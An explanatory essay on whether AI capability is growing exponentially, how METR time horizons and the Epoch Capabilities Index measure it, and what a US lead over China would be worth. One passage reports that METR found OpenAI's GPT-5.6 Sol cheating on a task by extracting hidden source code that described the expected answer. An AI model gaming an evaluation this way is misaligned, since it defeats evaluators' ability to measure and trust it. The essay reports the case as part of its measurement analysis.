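# Is AI capability growing exponentially without a plateau, and what would that mean for one country's lead over another?

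## What is claimed about AI growth and national leads

Many of the people who build the most capable AI models say that the models are improving exponentially and that they see no sign of a plateau. Some of them, and some politicians, conclude that if AI improves this fast, a country's lead of a year or two over a rival, or even a few months, is very valuable. The argument nearly always concerns the United States, whose companies make the strongest models, and China, whose companies follow them. The claim about growth and the claim about the value of a lead need different evidence.

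Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, makes this claim in full in *2028*, a policy paper published on 14 May 2026. It predicts that future models will be "exponentially more capable" than its Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find and combine software vulnerabilities on its own, and that they will matter correspondingly more for national security. Anthropic argues that if the United States and its allies act now to cut off China's access to American chips and models, they may secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, and that a lead of that size by 2028 would be "enormously advantageous". An American model released in 2028 would then have no Chinese equal until 2029 or 2030. The 12 to 24 months is a target, and Anthropic describes the present lead only as "at least several months".

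In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested that a nation three years behind in AI could be like medieval swordsmen facing Second World War Marines. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) quotes President Trump making a similar claim, that "whoever wins AI wins".

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei says it is "not certain" that the exponential will continue, though he points to its record of about a decade. By September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) was asking developers to slow down because AI had advanced drastically faster since the summer. Kumari adds that he sees the American lead over China as limiting how far they can slow down. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the claim, since it competes with Chinese developers and would benefit from all the measures it recommends (tighter chip controls, penalties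 for copying American models, and government help in exporting American AI). This interest is a reason to check each step of the argument separately, though it doesn't refute the claim.

### How developers build, test and copy a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models in existence at a given date. The term refers to a model's rank rather than a fixed level of ability, so a model stops being a frontier model when better ones appear.

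Developers train such a model by running huge quantities of text and other data through thousands of specialised chips, which adjust billions of internal numbers, called parameters or weights, until the model's outputs are good. Training compute is the amount of calculation this takes. "Compute" can also mean the chips themselves, or the calculation a finished model needs to answer its users. More compute and data have so far produced better models in a fairly predictable way, a pattern known as scaling laws. Satariano, Mozur and colleagues, in *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence*, describe confidence in these laws as the motive for the present boom in data centres.

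Testers compare AI models by giving them all the same benchmark, a fixed set of tasks such as exam questions or programming jobs, and scoring them in the same way. But developers can tune a model to a well-known benchmark, as the news outlet SAN warns in *The US is winning the AI race*. SAN also lists compute, talent, investment and adoption as ways to compare countries, and a country can be ahead on one of these and behind on another.

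A rival can stay close without matching the leader's chips. Some developers release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Chinese companies have often done this, although Anthropic thinks they now tend to keep their best models to themselves. Another route is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. This is much cheaper than developing the same abilities from scratch, but it requires access to the stronger model and, according to Anthropic, a minimum amount of compute. Anthropic accuses Chinese labs of gaining access through thousands of fraudulent accounts. Outsiders can't easily measure how much distillation has helped these labs. Lennart Heim, an AI policy researcher whom Ostrovsky (2026) interviewed for *6 Graphs That Show Where the U.S. Leads China on AI*, expects that the gap between US and Chinese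 models would be bigger without it.

American chip export controls restrict the sale to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* dates the first sweeping set to October 2022, and by 2023 the rules covered both the chips and the machines. The United States has since both tightened and loosened the controls. Ostrovsky reports that in January 2026 the Trump administration announced rules that could let Chinese companies buy up to 890,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips, but Chinese customs officials then reportedly blocked the imports. The law covers the sale of chips but not their remote use, so a Chinese company can train a model on restricted chips in a data centre in Southeast Asia.

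### Why the comparison is between the United States and China

Anthropic says China is the only country besides the United States with well-funded, highly skilled labs trying to reach the frontier of AI. Dan Wang, in the Hoover Institution's *America and China*, says the United States has roughly seven times China's computing capacity, but he also counts electricity, researchers and manufacturing among China's strengths.

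Politics helps explain the focus on national leads. On 20 January 2025, the day of Trump's inauguration, the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, which American observers compared to Sputnik. The administration later named its AI plan "Winning the Race". According to The Cairo Review's critical account, the focus began earlier, when American policymakers' worry in 2021 and 2022 about anyone misusing advanced AI later turned into a policy of slowing China down.

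National labels fit the AI industry only loosely. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, points out in ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* that Perplexity, an American start-up, offers its subscribers a model made by the Chinese company Moonshot. When a Chinese developer publishes a model's weights, American firms can use the model too. A country's "lead" therefore means that its developers had a given capability earlier, which does not necessarily mean that others cannot use it.

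### Two objections

One common objection is that every exponential levels off. In an epidemic, for example, infections multiply while nearly everyone is susceptible, then slow as fewer people are left to infect. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* adds the example of the airspeed record, which rose through several generations of engines, each improving until it reached its limits. The record then stopped at about 3,500 km/h because nobody had sufficient reason to pay for the next generation.

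The essay accepts that AI growth will level off eventually but denies that this helps anyone predict when. United Nations forecasters have repeatedly predicted that falling birth rates were about to steady, and energy forecasters have made much the same mistake about the growth of solar power; both trends continued for years. For someone who knows nothing about the cause of a trend, the essay recommends Lindy's law, the rule that a process will probably last about as long again as it has lasted already. By this rule, if the AI trend began in 2019, it has an even chance of lasting at least another seven years. The essay assumes a distribution in which a trend that has run for *t* years has a *t*/(*t* + *s*) chance of lasting *s* more years, so the chance that this one ends within two years is 1 − 7/9, or 22 per cent. The essay admits that the rule is for people who don't know the cause of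 a trend, and people do know a good deal about chips, money and data. The rule is useful for showing that the certainty of an eventual end is no reason to expect one soon.

Ding doubts that a short lead in AI models matters much, because a technology has to spread through a country's firms, offices and armed forces before it changes the balance of power. Anthropic maintains that a government could deploy a new AI capability "in weeks, not years". Ding replies in ChinAI that general-purpose technologies, those with uses across the whole economy, have taken decades to spread, a pattern he reports finding in more than ten cases. Electricity changed armies slowly, and mostly through communications, transport and logistics rather than new weapons. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, also says that companies can be slow to adopt improving models for "human reasons" such as procurement and change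 management, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic President Daniela Amodei says "the exponential continues until it doesn't"*.

The history of electrification is good evidence about how soon a whole economy changes, but weaker evidence about a tool that a small team of specialists can use on the day they receive it. By Anthropic's account, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in April 2026, with access to Mythos Preview, than in all of 2025. Ding accepts that AI could differ from earlier technologies, especially if AI systems start to speed up their own development, but he expects that organisations would still need time to adopt it. Anthropic concedes that China could make up for weaker models by adopting them faster and more widely. The two sides disagree less about whether adoption matters than about how long it takes, which may well vary by use.

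### The curve and the worth of a lead are separate questions

Ding's objection could be right even if AI improves exponentially for another twenty years. A levelling-off in 2035 would not lower the value of a lead in 2028. An example with savings shows why the questions about AI growth and national leads need separate answers.

Two sisters deposit the same sum in accounts that double in value every ten years, the elder a year before the younger. Both balances grow exponentially without a plateau. Once both have deposited, the elder always has about 7 per cent more, since 2^(1/10) is about 1.07. In the terms used for countries, the younger sister's *lag* is one year and the *capability gap* is about 7 per cent.

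If two sisters each want a car that sells at a fixed price, the only difference is that the younger buys hers a year later. If they bid against each other for one house, the elder wins it and the younger gets nothing, even though she is only slightly poorer. The growth curve and the lag are the same in both cases, so the difference in outcome comes from what they want to buy. The elder would win the auction even without exponential growth. If both sisters kept their money in a drawer and added the same amount every month, she would still have more to bid because she started earlier.

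The value of a lead in AI depends on what the AI is used for. A medicine that a country's researchers discover a year late still cures its patients, but a flaw in an opponent's software is most useful to whoever finds it before the opponent repairs it. The rate of growth matters too, because a one-year lag means a fourfold gap if doubling takes six months.

### Four shapes of growth

A quantity grows exponentially, in the mathematical sense, if it multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time, as the sisters' savings do at 7 per cent a year. In ordinary speech "exponential" means very fast. Most of the growth patterns people propose for AI take one of four shapes. Let *h*(*t*) be the value of some measure of capability at time *t*, such as the length in hours of the tasks a model can complete, and let *h*0 be its value at the start, which is one hour in the numbers below.

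| Shape | Formula | Start | After 1 year | After 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | h(t) = h0 + a × t | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Exponential | h(t) = h0 × 2^(t/D) | 1 | 2 | 16 |
| Logistic | h(t) = K / (1 + (K/h0 − 1) × 2^(−t/D)) | 1 | 1.8 | 6.4 |
| Faster than exponential | h(t) = h0 × (1 − t/T)^(−k) | 1 | 2 | 148 |

Linear growth adds the same amount, *a*, every year, here one hour. Exponential growth has a constant doubling time, *D*, here one year.

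The logistic curve, also called a sigmoid or S-curve, starts almost like an exponential with doubling time *D* and then flattens towards a ceiling, *K*, here ten hours. Growth stops speeding up at the inflection point, which is at half the ceiling and which this example reaches after about 3.2 years. In faster-than-exponential growth, the doubling time keeps shrinking. The example assumes that the first doubling takes a year and each later one takes a fifth less time than the one before, which gives *T* = 5 years and *k* of about 3.1. The formula approaches infinity as *t* approaches *T*, so a real quantity might follow it for some years but not all the way.

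After one year the four curves are nearly impossible to tell apart. After four, the highest stands at about thirty times the lowest.

Satariano and colleagues cite an estimate by the research firm Epoch AI of about 20 million AI chips worldwide in August 2026, with the number doubling roughly every nine months. At that rate, a tenfold rise would take 3.3 doublings, or about 30 months, which roughly fits their figure of 200 million by the end of 2028. But ten times as many chips need not mean ten times the capability. When Amodei writes that scaling laws predict an exponential increase in cognitive capabilities, he means an increase with computing power. Predicting how capabilities will grow over time also requires knowing how fast computing power will grow, which depends on how long investors keep paying for it.

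Amodei has also argued for the steepest of the four shapes. In January 2026 he wrote that a continued exponential probably understates the coming pace, because AI already writes much of the code at Anthropic and so helps to build its own successors. Anthropic's phrase "exponentially more capable" is less precise than any of the formulas, because the company specifies neither a scale nor a doubling time. Testing the claim requires choosing an *h* and estimating a *D*, and the same models can follow different curves on different scales.

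## How capability is measured and on which scales it grows exponentially

The simplest candidate for *h* is a model's percentage score on a benchmark. Such a score can't grow exponentially for long, because it can't exceed 100. A model that scores 10 per cent can double its score only three times.

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the top that it no longer separates them. According to Epoch AI, this tends to happen within one to three years. Scores on a single benchmark therefore plateau however fast the models are improving. Scores near zero are just as uninformative. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that GPT-2 was much better than the original GPT, yet both would score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems.

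The LessWrong essay *a benchmark is a sensor* describes a trade-off between a benchmark's sensitivity and its range. A thousand questions of equal difficulty detect small differences, but only among models near that level. If the difficulty varies widely, the same number of questions covers many more models, but there are so few at each level that the results are noisy.

Scores also depend on the harness, the software that connects a model to the test. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI launched in September 2026, scored 99.9 per cent on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3 with one harness and 62.7 per cent with the benchmark's neutral harness, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. The model saturated the test only with the first harness.

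### The time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, avoids the ceiling by measuring task difficulty in human working time, which has no upper limit. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as how long skilled people typically need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

The researchers assembled 170 tasks. Sixty-six take a person between one and thirty seconds, such as picking the shell script out of four files. Ninety-seven take between a minute and thirty hours. One of these, writing a program to convert data from one format to another, takes 56 minutes. The other seven are eight-hour problems in machine-learning research.

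METR timed professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity as they attempted the tasks. They had about five years' experience on average and made over 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours. A task's length, *t*, is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, which one very slow attempt affects less than it would the ordinary mean. METR's researchers had to estimate the length of 21 tasks. Each model then tried each task about eight times, and software scored every attempt as a success or a failure.

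For each model, METR then fits a curve that relates the chance of success, *p*, to the length of the task:

p = σ(β × (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The fitting procedure finds the values of *h* and β that best match the model's record of successes and failures. The parameter *h* is the model's 50% horizon, because for a task of exactly that length the two logarithms cancel and σ(0) is one half. The parameter β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

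GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes on METR's original tasks, as the LessWrong user tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform*. Those figures imply a β of about 0.8, and the same curve gives GPT-5 a success rate of about 26% on eight-hour tasks.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long a task takes a person, not how long a model can work alone. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which METR keeps up to date. The human times come from people new to the project, like a freelancer or a recent hire. On some real jobs from METR's own code, Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it.

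### Horizons from GPT-4 to Claude Mythos Preview

In January, METR (2026) re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models on a larger set of 228 tasks. The estimates were 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 (released in March 2023), an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 3 hours 34 minutes for GPT-5 and 5 hours 20 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5.

Two months later METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its regression. An extra term had made every curve slightly too shallow, which inflated the 50% horizons of the strongest models. Removing it lowered the results for recent models by up to 20 per cent and put Claude Opus 4.6 at 11 hours 59 minutes. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and noted that its current tasks can't reliably measure anything above 16 hours. That lower bound is about 270 times GPT-4's horizon, or eight doublings in a little over three years.

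The 80% horizons are much shorter than the 50% horizons. Kwa and colleagues found them to be a quarter to a sixth as long, and METR's March figures imply an 80% horizon of only about 70 minutes for Opus 4.6, roughly a tenth of its 50% horizon. The gap is this wide because length is only a rough guide to what a model finds hard. If success depended on length alone, a model would complete nearly everything below its horizon and nearly nothing above it, and the two horizons would almost coincide. Among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The overall success rate reaches 80% only among much shorter tasks, where those the model can't do are rare enough.

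Part of the difference between the 50% and 80% horizons may come from the method. Models occasionally fail very easy tasks, and those failures flatten the fitted curve. When METR tried other reasonable curves, recent models' 50% horizons fell by up to 35 per cent and their 80% horizons rose by up to 100 per cent.

Even 80% is a low standard for work that nobody checks. If GPT-5's curve held up to 99%, its 99% horizon would be about half a minute. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more very short tasks. But the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at almost the same rate, so the choice between them affects the level of the trend far more than its slope.

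### Ability scores

Item response theory, a method from the testing of people, estimates the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question together, from the pattern of right and wrong answers. In its simplest form, the chance of a right answer is:

p = σ(ability − difficulty)

When ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is 50 per cent. One more unit of ability raises it to 73 per cent, a second to 88 and a third to 95. Each unit multiplies the odds by the same factor, about 2.7, but adds fewer percentage points than the one before. Ability can therefore keep rising steadily while the score on any one test flattens.

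The method can also compare models that have never taken the same test. Suppose model A takes tests 1 and 2, and model B takes tests 2 and 3. Their results on test 2 show which model is stronger, so an analyst can work out whether test 1 is harder than test 3, although neither model took both. The analyst can then compare a model that took only test 1 with a model that took only test 3.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) works on this principle. Ho and colleagues developed its method, which uses a model's average score on each benchmark instead of its answers to individual questions. Their formula is score = σ(α × (C − D)), where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and α is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. They fitted it to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation,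 uses the same kind of scale to compare American and Chinese models.

Capability on such a scale has no natural zero or unit. Adding 10 to every *C* and *D* leaves the predicted scores unchanged, and so does doubling every *C* and *D* while halving every α. Epoch AI therefore fixes the scale by convention, setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Because the zero is arbitrary, a rise from 130 to 143 is not a 10 per cent improvement, just as 22°C is not 10 per cent hotter than 20°C. Differences are meaningful, because Epoch AI intends a 10-point rise to be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, which has no maximum.

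Epoch AI estimates that the best ECI score has risen by about 14 to 15 points a year since 2024. OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to a report on the Russian technology site ixbt.com, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Both figures describe linear growth.

### Why one history has two shapes

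METR's horizons grow exponentially and the ECI grows linearly, but these results are consistent. The two formulas are nearly identical, with *C* and *D* in Epoch AI's taking the place of log *h* and log *t* in METR's. METR plots *h* itself, while Epoch AI plots *C*, which behaves like log *h*. When *h* doubles at regular intervals, its logarithm rises by the same amount each time, so exponential growth in *h* appears as linear growth on Epoch AI's scale.

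The mathematics did not guarantee this agreement, because METR takes difficulty from human working times and Epoch AI infers it from the models' own scores. Ho and colleagues tested the connection by fitting a line on about 60 per cent of the models in METR's data and checking it on the rest. The fit was good, with an R² of 0.85 (1 would be perfect), and gave this conversion, with the horizon in minutes:

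horizon = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58)

The formula predicts a horizon of about three hours for GPT-5, and METR later measured just over three and a half. The table lists METR's horizons from January 2026 alongside the capability scores that Ho and colleagues calculated.

| Model | 50% horizon (minutes) | Doublings since GPT-4 | Capability, C |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 3.5 | 0 | 1.60 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 | 4.1 | 2.22 |
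| o3 | 121 | 5.1 | 2.51 |
| GPT-5 | 214 | 5.9 | 2.65 |

The horizon grew about sixtyfold between GPT-4 and GPT-5, while *C* rose by about one unit. Ho and colleagues estimate that *C* at the frontier rises by 0.55 a year, which by their conversion multiplies the horizon by exp(3.69 × 0.55), or about 7.6, every year. Epoch AI's rule of thumb gives a similar rate. When it launched the ECI, five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's horizon, so 14 points a year would be 2.8 doublings, or about a sevenfold rise.

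The benchmark data fit a straight line and an exponential equally well. Let A = e^C and B = e^D. Then σ(C − D) equals A / (A + B), so an index built on *A* would predict every score just as well as one built on *C*. With *C* rising by 0.55 a year, *A* grows exponentially and doubles every 15 months. An index built on *A* to the power of 3.69 would fit equally well and would double about every four months. The choice of scale determines both whether the growth counts as exponential and how long each doubling takes.

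### Small gains in accuracy, large gains in length

A simpler example, from Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, shows how both descriptions can fit one improvement. Suppose that a task consists of many steps, that a model gets each step right with probability *p*, and that a single error ruins the whole task. The chance of completing *n* steps is then p^n. Setting this equal to a required success rate, *s*, and solving for *n* gives the longest task the model can complete at that rate:

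n = ln(s) / ln(p)

| Accuracy per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 |

Raising accuracy from 99 to 99.9 per cent adds less than one percentage point but makes the feasible task ten times longer. If a developer cut the error rate to a tenth every two years, a graph of accuracy would flatten out just below 100 per cent and look like diminishing returns. Over the same period, task length would grow exponentially, and the number of nines in the accuracy figure would rise in a straight line.

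The formula assumes that every step has the same chance of success, independent of the others, and that the model never repairs a mistake. Sinha and colleagues found that these assumptions do not hold for real models. They gave each model a list that paired five-letter words with numbers, then fed it words one at a time and asked for a running total, a task that required no planning or outside knowledge. Nearly all the models got the first step right, but even the best in this test, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50 per cent accuracy within 15 turns when it had to answer without reasoning first. Accuracy dropped over the run partly because models made more mistakes when their input included their own earlier mistakes. Models trained to reason before answering did not have this weakness, and GPT-5 completed more than 2,100 steps in one go.

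The formula also puts the 80% horizon at about a third of the 50% horizon for every model, whereas METR measured a quarter to a sixth. One would expect a lower ratio if some tasks are harder than others of the same length. The formula explains how small gains can add up, but it would be a poor predictor of a particular model's horizon.

### No unit is the right one

To say that AI capability is growing exponentially, or that it has plateaued, one needs a scale on which each extra unit means the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius means the same increase in temperature. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no such scale exists, because every available measure tracks something related to capability and may distort it.

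Time horizons avoid part of this objection because hours have a true zero, so it makes sense to say that a horizon has doubled. But the measurements don't show that going from one hour to two is as much progress as going from 100 hours to 200. That depends on what someone wants from the model. A company that pays people by the hour might reasonably value a 20-hour horizon at twice a 10-hour one. An intelligence agency that needs a 15-hour job done cares mainly about whether the horizon reaches 15 hours. A 5 per cent success rate is useless for filing tax returns, but it could be very valuable for proving theorems if a computer can check the proofs.

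Whether capability grows exponentially therefore depends on what is measured and in what unit. Anthropic's prediction of "exponentially more capable" models could prove true when capability is measured in hours of human work, even if the same models show linear progress in ECI points.

The lag between two countries depends less on the choice of scale. If a Chinese model reaches in October the level an American model reached in March, the lag is seven months whether the graph shows *h* or its logarithm. The size of the capability gap, however, does depend on the scale. If the leader stays five ECI points ahead, its horizon is always about twice the follower's, so the difference is about one hour when the follower's horizon is one hour and about 100 hours when it is 100 hours.

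Changing the set of tests, and not only the unit, can also change the measured lag. Giving each model a single score treats capability as one thing, but Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than their overall scores predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involved images. Epoch AI also sees some evidence that makers of open-weight models tune them to benchmarks more aggressively than other developers do. If so, the index makes those models look closer to the frontier than they are.

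### Where the measurements run out

METR's enlarged set of 228 tasks includes 31 that take a person eight hours or more, none longer than 30 hours. People have been timed on only five of those 31, and the other lengths are estimates. The result for a model near the top of this range can therefore depend on a handful of tasks. Opus 4.6's horizon falls from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes if METR leaves out the publicly available tasks, mostly because the model did very well on a few of them. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them.

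In its March analysis, METR altered Opus 4.6's record so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this improved the record, the estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because the curve was steeper without the failures on easy tasks. Errors in the task lengths also affect the estimate. METR calculates that about one in five human timings is off by more than a factor of three, and that correcting for such errors might lower Opus 4.6's horizon by 25 to 40 per cent, though it is very unsure of the figure.

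A model that cheats can make the measurement useless. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. If cheating counts as failure, which is METR's usual rule, the 50% horizon is 11.3 hours. If METR discards the attempts that involved cheating, the horizon is 71 hours, with a 95% interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. If cheating counts as success, the horizon is over 270 hours. METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

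The tasks also come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and have clear instructions and answers that a computer can check. Kwa and colleagues found that models do worse on "messier" tasks of the same length, but improved on them at a similar pace. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to areas such as self-driving and using ordinary computer programs, with less reliable data. METR found similar exponential trends there but very different horizons, and expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR similarly warned in November 2026 that the benchmark index Anthropic uses internally covers easily checked tasks and might exaggerate the real improvement.

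OpenAI's figures on its own research work suggest how large the difference can be. By October 2026, its agents were completing 46 per cent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. They were completing 35 per cent of tasks that would take four to eight hours. These figures roughly imply a 50% horizon of a little over two hours for this work, far below the 16 hours or more that METR measured for Mythos Preview. Success rates ranged from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for writing the code that serves models to users. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam takes such data as proof that METR's chart and the forecasts built on it greatly overstate what AI can do in real research.

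The two figures are not fully comparable. OpenAI warns that its staff may have changed which tasks they hand to agents as the agents improved. A two-hour job at OpenAI might also take a METR contractor much longer, if the estimates assume a researcher who already knows the project. Still, Naam has good reason to object when people treat a benchmark horizon as the length of job a model can take over in an office.

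METR has since begun to widen its tests. In September, METR (2026) assessed Claude Opus 5.5 on five separate tasks, including one that tests reasoning about conceptual arguments. On 20 November it published a larger update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update includes far longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models were weaker at work that called for judgment. For example, METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful.

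## Whether the data show an exponential, a levelling curve or something faster

A logistic curve starts out so much like an exponential that a record of exponential growth can't rule out a plateau. An exponential grows at a constant proportional rate, *r*. A logistic curve with ceiling *K* grows at this rate:

growth rate = r × (1 − h/K)

When *h* is one tenth of the ceiling, the growth rate is 90 per cent of *r*, so the doubling time is only 11 per cent longer than at the start. The doubling time is a third longer when *h* reaches a quarter of the ceiling, and twice as long when *h* reaches half the ceiling, which is the inflection point.

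An 11 per cent slowdown is too small to see in the data on time horizons. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, a statistical reanalysis of METR's results, puts the doubling time at 4.3 months, with a 95 per cent interval from 3.7 to 5.1. An 11 per cent slowdown would lengthen it to 4.8 months, well inside that interval. A logistic curve has slowed by that much when it reaches a tenth of its ceiling, and it is then only about 3.2 of its original doubling times, or 14 months here, from its inflection point. The data could therefore show no sign of a slowdown little more than a year before growth began to flatten.

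The height of the ceiling is just as hard to predict from early data. METR does not fit a logistic curve to its time horizons because small differences in the early data produce "wildly different asymptotes", or ceilings.

The reanalysis fitted four curves to the same results: an exponential, two that grow faster than an exponential and one that levels off. All four fit about equally well, but their forecasts differ. The exponential reaches a one-month horizon in September 2028, the two faster curves reach it in November 2027 and January 2028, and the levelling curve almost never reaches it. (The dates suggest that "one month" means a calendar month of about 730 hours, not a working month of about 170.) For a horizon of 125 years, the gap between the exponential and the fastest curve widens from ten months to two and a half years. The intervals around these dates are too narrow because the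 reanalysis treats the human completion times as exact.

### The case for a plateau

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026), a University of Pennsylvania preprint dated 9 February, makes the best-developed argument for a plateau. It fits a logistic curve by release date to METR's time horizons for 15 models that were each at the frontier when they came out, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The curve's inflection point falls on 6 June 2025, eight months before the preprint. METR's own logistic fit, with data up to March 2025, had put the inflection point far in the future.

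Ge and colleagues also offer an explanation of why growth would level off. They think two technologies produced it. The first was the base model, which developers improved by adding data and parameters until the cost became prohibitive. The second was reasoning, in which developers train a model to work through a problem in writing before it answers. OpenAI introduced this with o1-preview in September 2024. The researchers combine the two in one formula:

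h = γ1 × B × (1 + γ2 × R)

*B* is the capability of the base model, *R* is the quality of its reasoning (zero for models without any), and γ1 and γ2 set how much each contributes. Both *B* and *R* follow logistic curves over time. When the researchers fitted the formula to METR's data, they got an inflection point of 21 November 2024 for base models and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. On this account, reasoning began driving growth just as base models were levelling off, so total capability looked like one unbroken exponential.

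The paper includes a theorem about any number of logistic technologies multiplied together, with their inflection points at equal intervals. Before the first inflection point, the product grows exponentially. Each time a technology levels off, the product's proportional growth rate falls, and when the last one levels off, the product does too. Growth then continues only if someone invents another technology to multiply by.

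The theorem takes the number of technologies as given, so it can't show that the supply will run out. Growth in this simplified version can also only slow down, whereas the growth of METR's horizons sped up around 2024. The formula with *B* and *R* can reproduce the speed-up, because *R* is zero until o1-preview.

The researchers compared five curves by their mean squared error, the average of the squared differences between each curve and METR's horizons. The errors must be in minutes, since no horizon in the data was longer than three hours.

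| Curve | Mean squared error | Typical error (square root) |
|---|---|---|
| Single logistic | 27.37 | 5 minutes |
| Base × reasoning, both logistic | 203.69 | 14 minutes |
| METR's exponential | 339.93 | 18 minutes |
| Base × reasoning, both flexible splines | 511.80 | 23 minutes |
| Base × reasoning, both exponential | 2,874.67 | 54 minutes |

The single logistic curve appears to fit much better than METR's exponential, but this result depends on measuring errors in minutes. If a curve puts a four-minute model at eight minutes, it is wrong by a factor of two but adds only 16 to the sum of squared errors. If it puts GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 10 per cent below its measured 2 hours 42 minutes, it adds about 260. The comparison therefore depends mostly on the last few models, and those from 2019 to 2023 hardly count.

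METR fitted its exponential to the logarithms of the horizons, where an error by a factor of two counts the same for every model. Ge and colleagues fitted the single logistic curve by minimising errors in minutes and then compared the curves by the same measure, which gave the logistic curve an advantage. They did not include an exponential fitted in the same way.

The horizons of the last few models are also very uncertain. METR's estimate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the model with the most influence on the fit, was among the least certain, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes.

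Ge and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They say that the comparison of errors is not fair, that they tested their curves only on the data used to fit them, and that their formula has more free parameters than METR's. They consider continued exponential growth plausible, and say they want to show how fragile existing forecasts are, not to make a rigorous forecast of their own. The title of *Position*, their version for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, is less cautious and states that AI capabilities "are not increasing exponentially".

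### How the plateau forecast did

Fitting the single logistic curve again to the same 15 models gives a ceiling of about three and a half hours.

METR published its result for Claude Opus 4.6 eleven days after the date on the preprint. The corrected horizon is just under 12 hours. The comparison is imperfect because METR had by then moved to its larger set of tasks, which tends to give longer horizons. GPT-5's horizon rose from 2 hours 17 minutes to 3 hours 34 minutes with the change. Raising the ceiling in the same proportion gives about five and a half hours. That is less than half of Opus 4.6's horizon, and about a third of the 16 hours or more that METR measured for Claude Mythos Preview. Leaving out the publicly available tasks cuts Opus 4.6's horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes, which is still above the raised ceiling.

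The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) allows a second test of the single logistic curve, one that doesn't depend on METR's tasks. Going from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's time horizon to the curve's ceiling would take less than half a doubling, or about two ECI points by Epoch AI's rule of thumb. But the frontier score rose by more than nine points on Epoch AI's index, from 153.1 for Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 to 162.5 for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, so the curve was wrong within months.

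The formula with base models and reasoning is harder to test because its projection flattens only after about 3 July 2026. Until then, it stays close to METR's original exponential, which doubled every seven months. Both projections were too low even before July. Doubling every seven months from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max would have given a horizon of about four hours by April 2026, or nearly seven hours on the larger set of tasks, compared with Mythos Preview's 16 hours. METR's November update found some capabilities still growing exponentially, which is evidence against a general plateau in the second half of the year.

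The idea behind the formula may still be right. Reasoning may have had a higher ceiling than Ge and colleagues estimated, or another technology may have multiplied its effect. But without a reliable estimate of the ceilings, nobody can use the idea to predict when a plateau will come.

### How much the age of a trend reveals

Astral Codex Ten lists this forecast first among plateaus that people announced too early, ahead of those for solar power and birth rates. The list shows that experts can make this mistake repeatedly, but not how often they make it, because the author chose cases in which the trend continued. It would also be easy to list trends that people extrapolated too far, such as the airspeed record.

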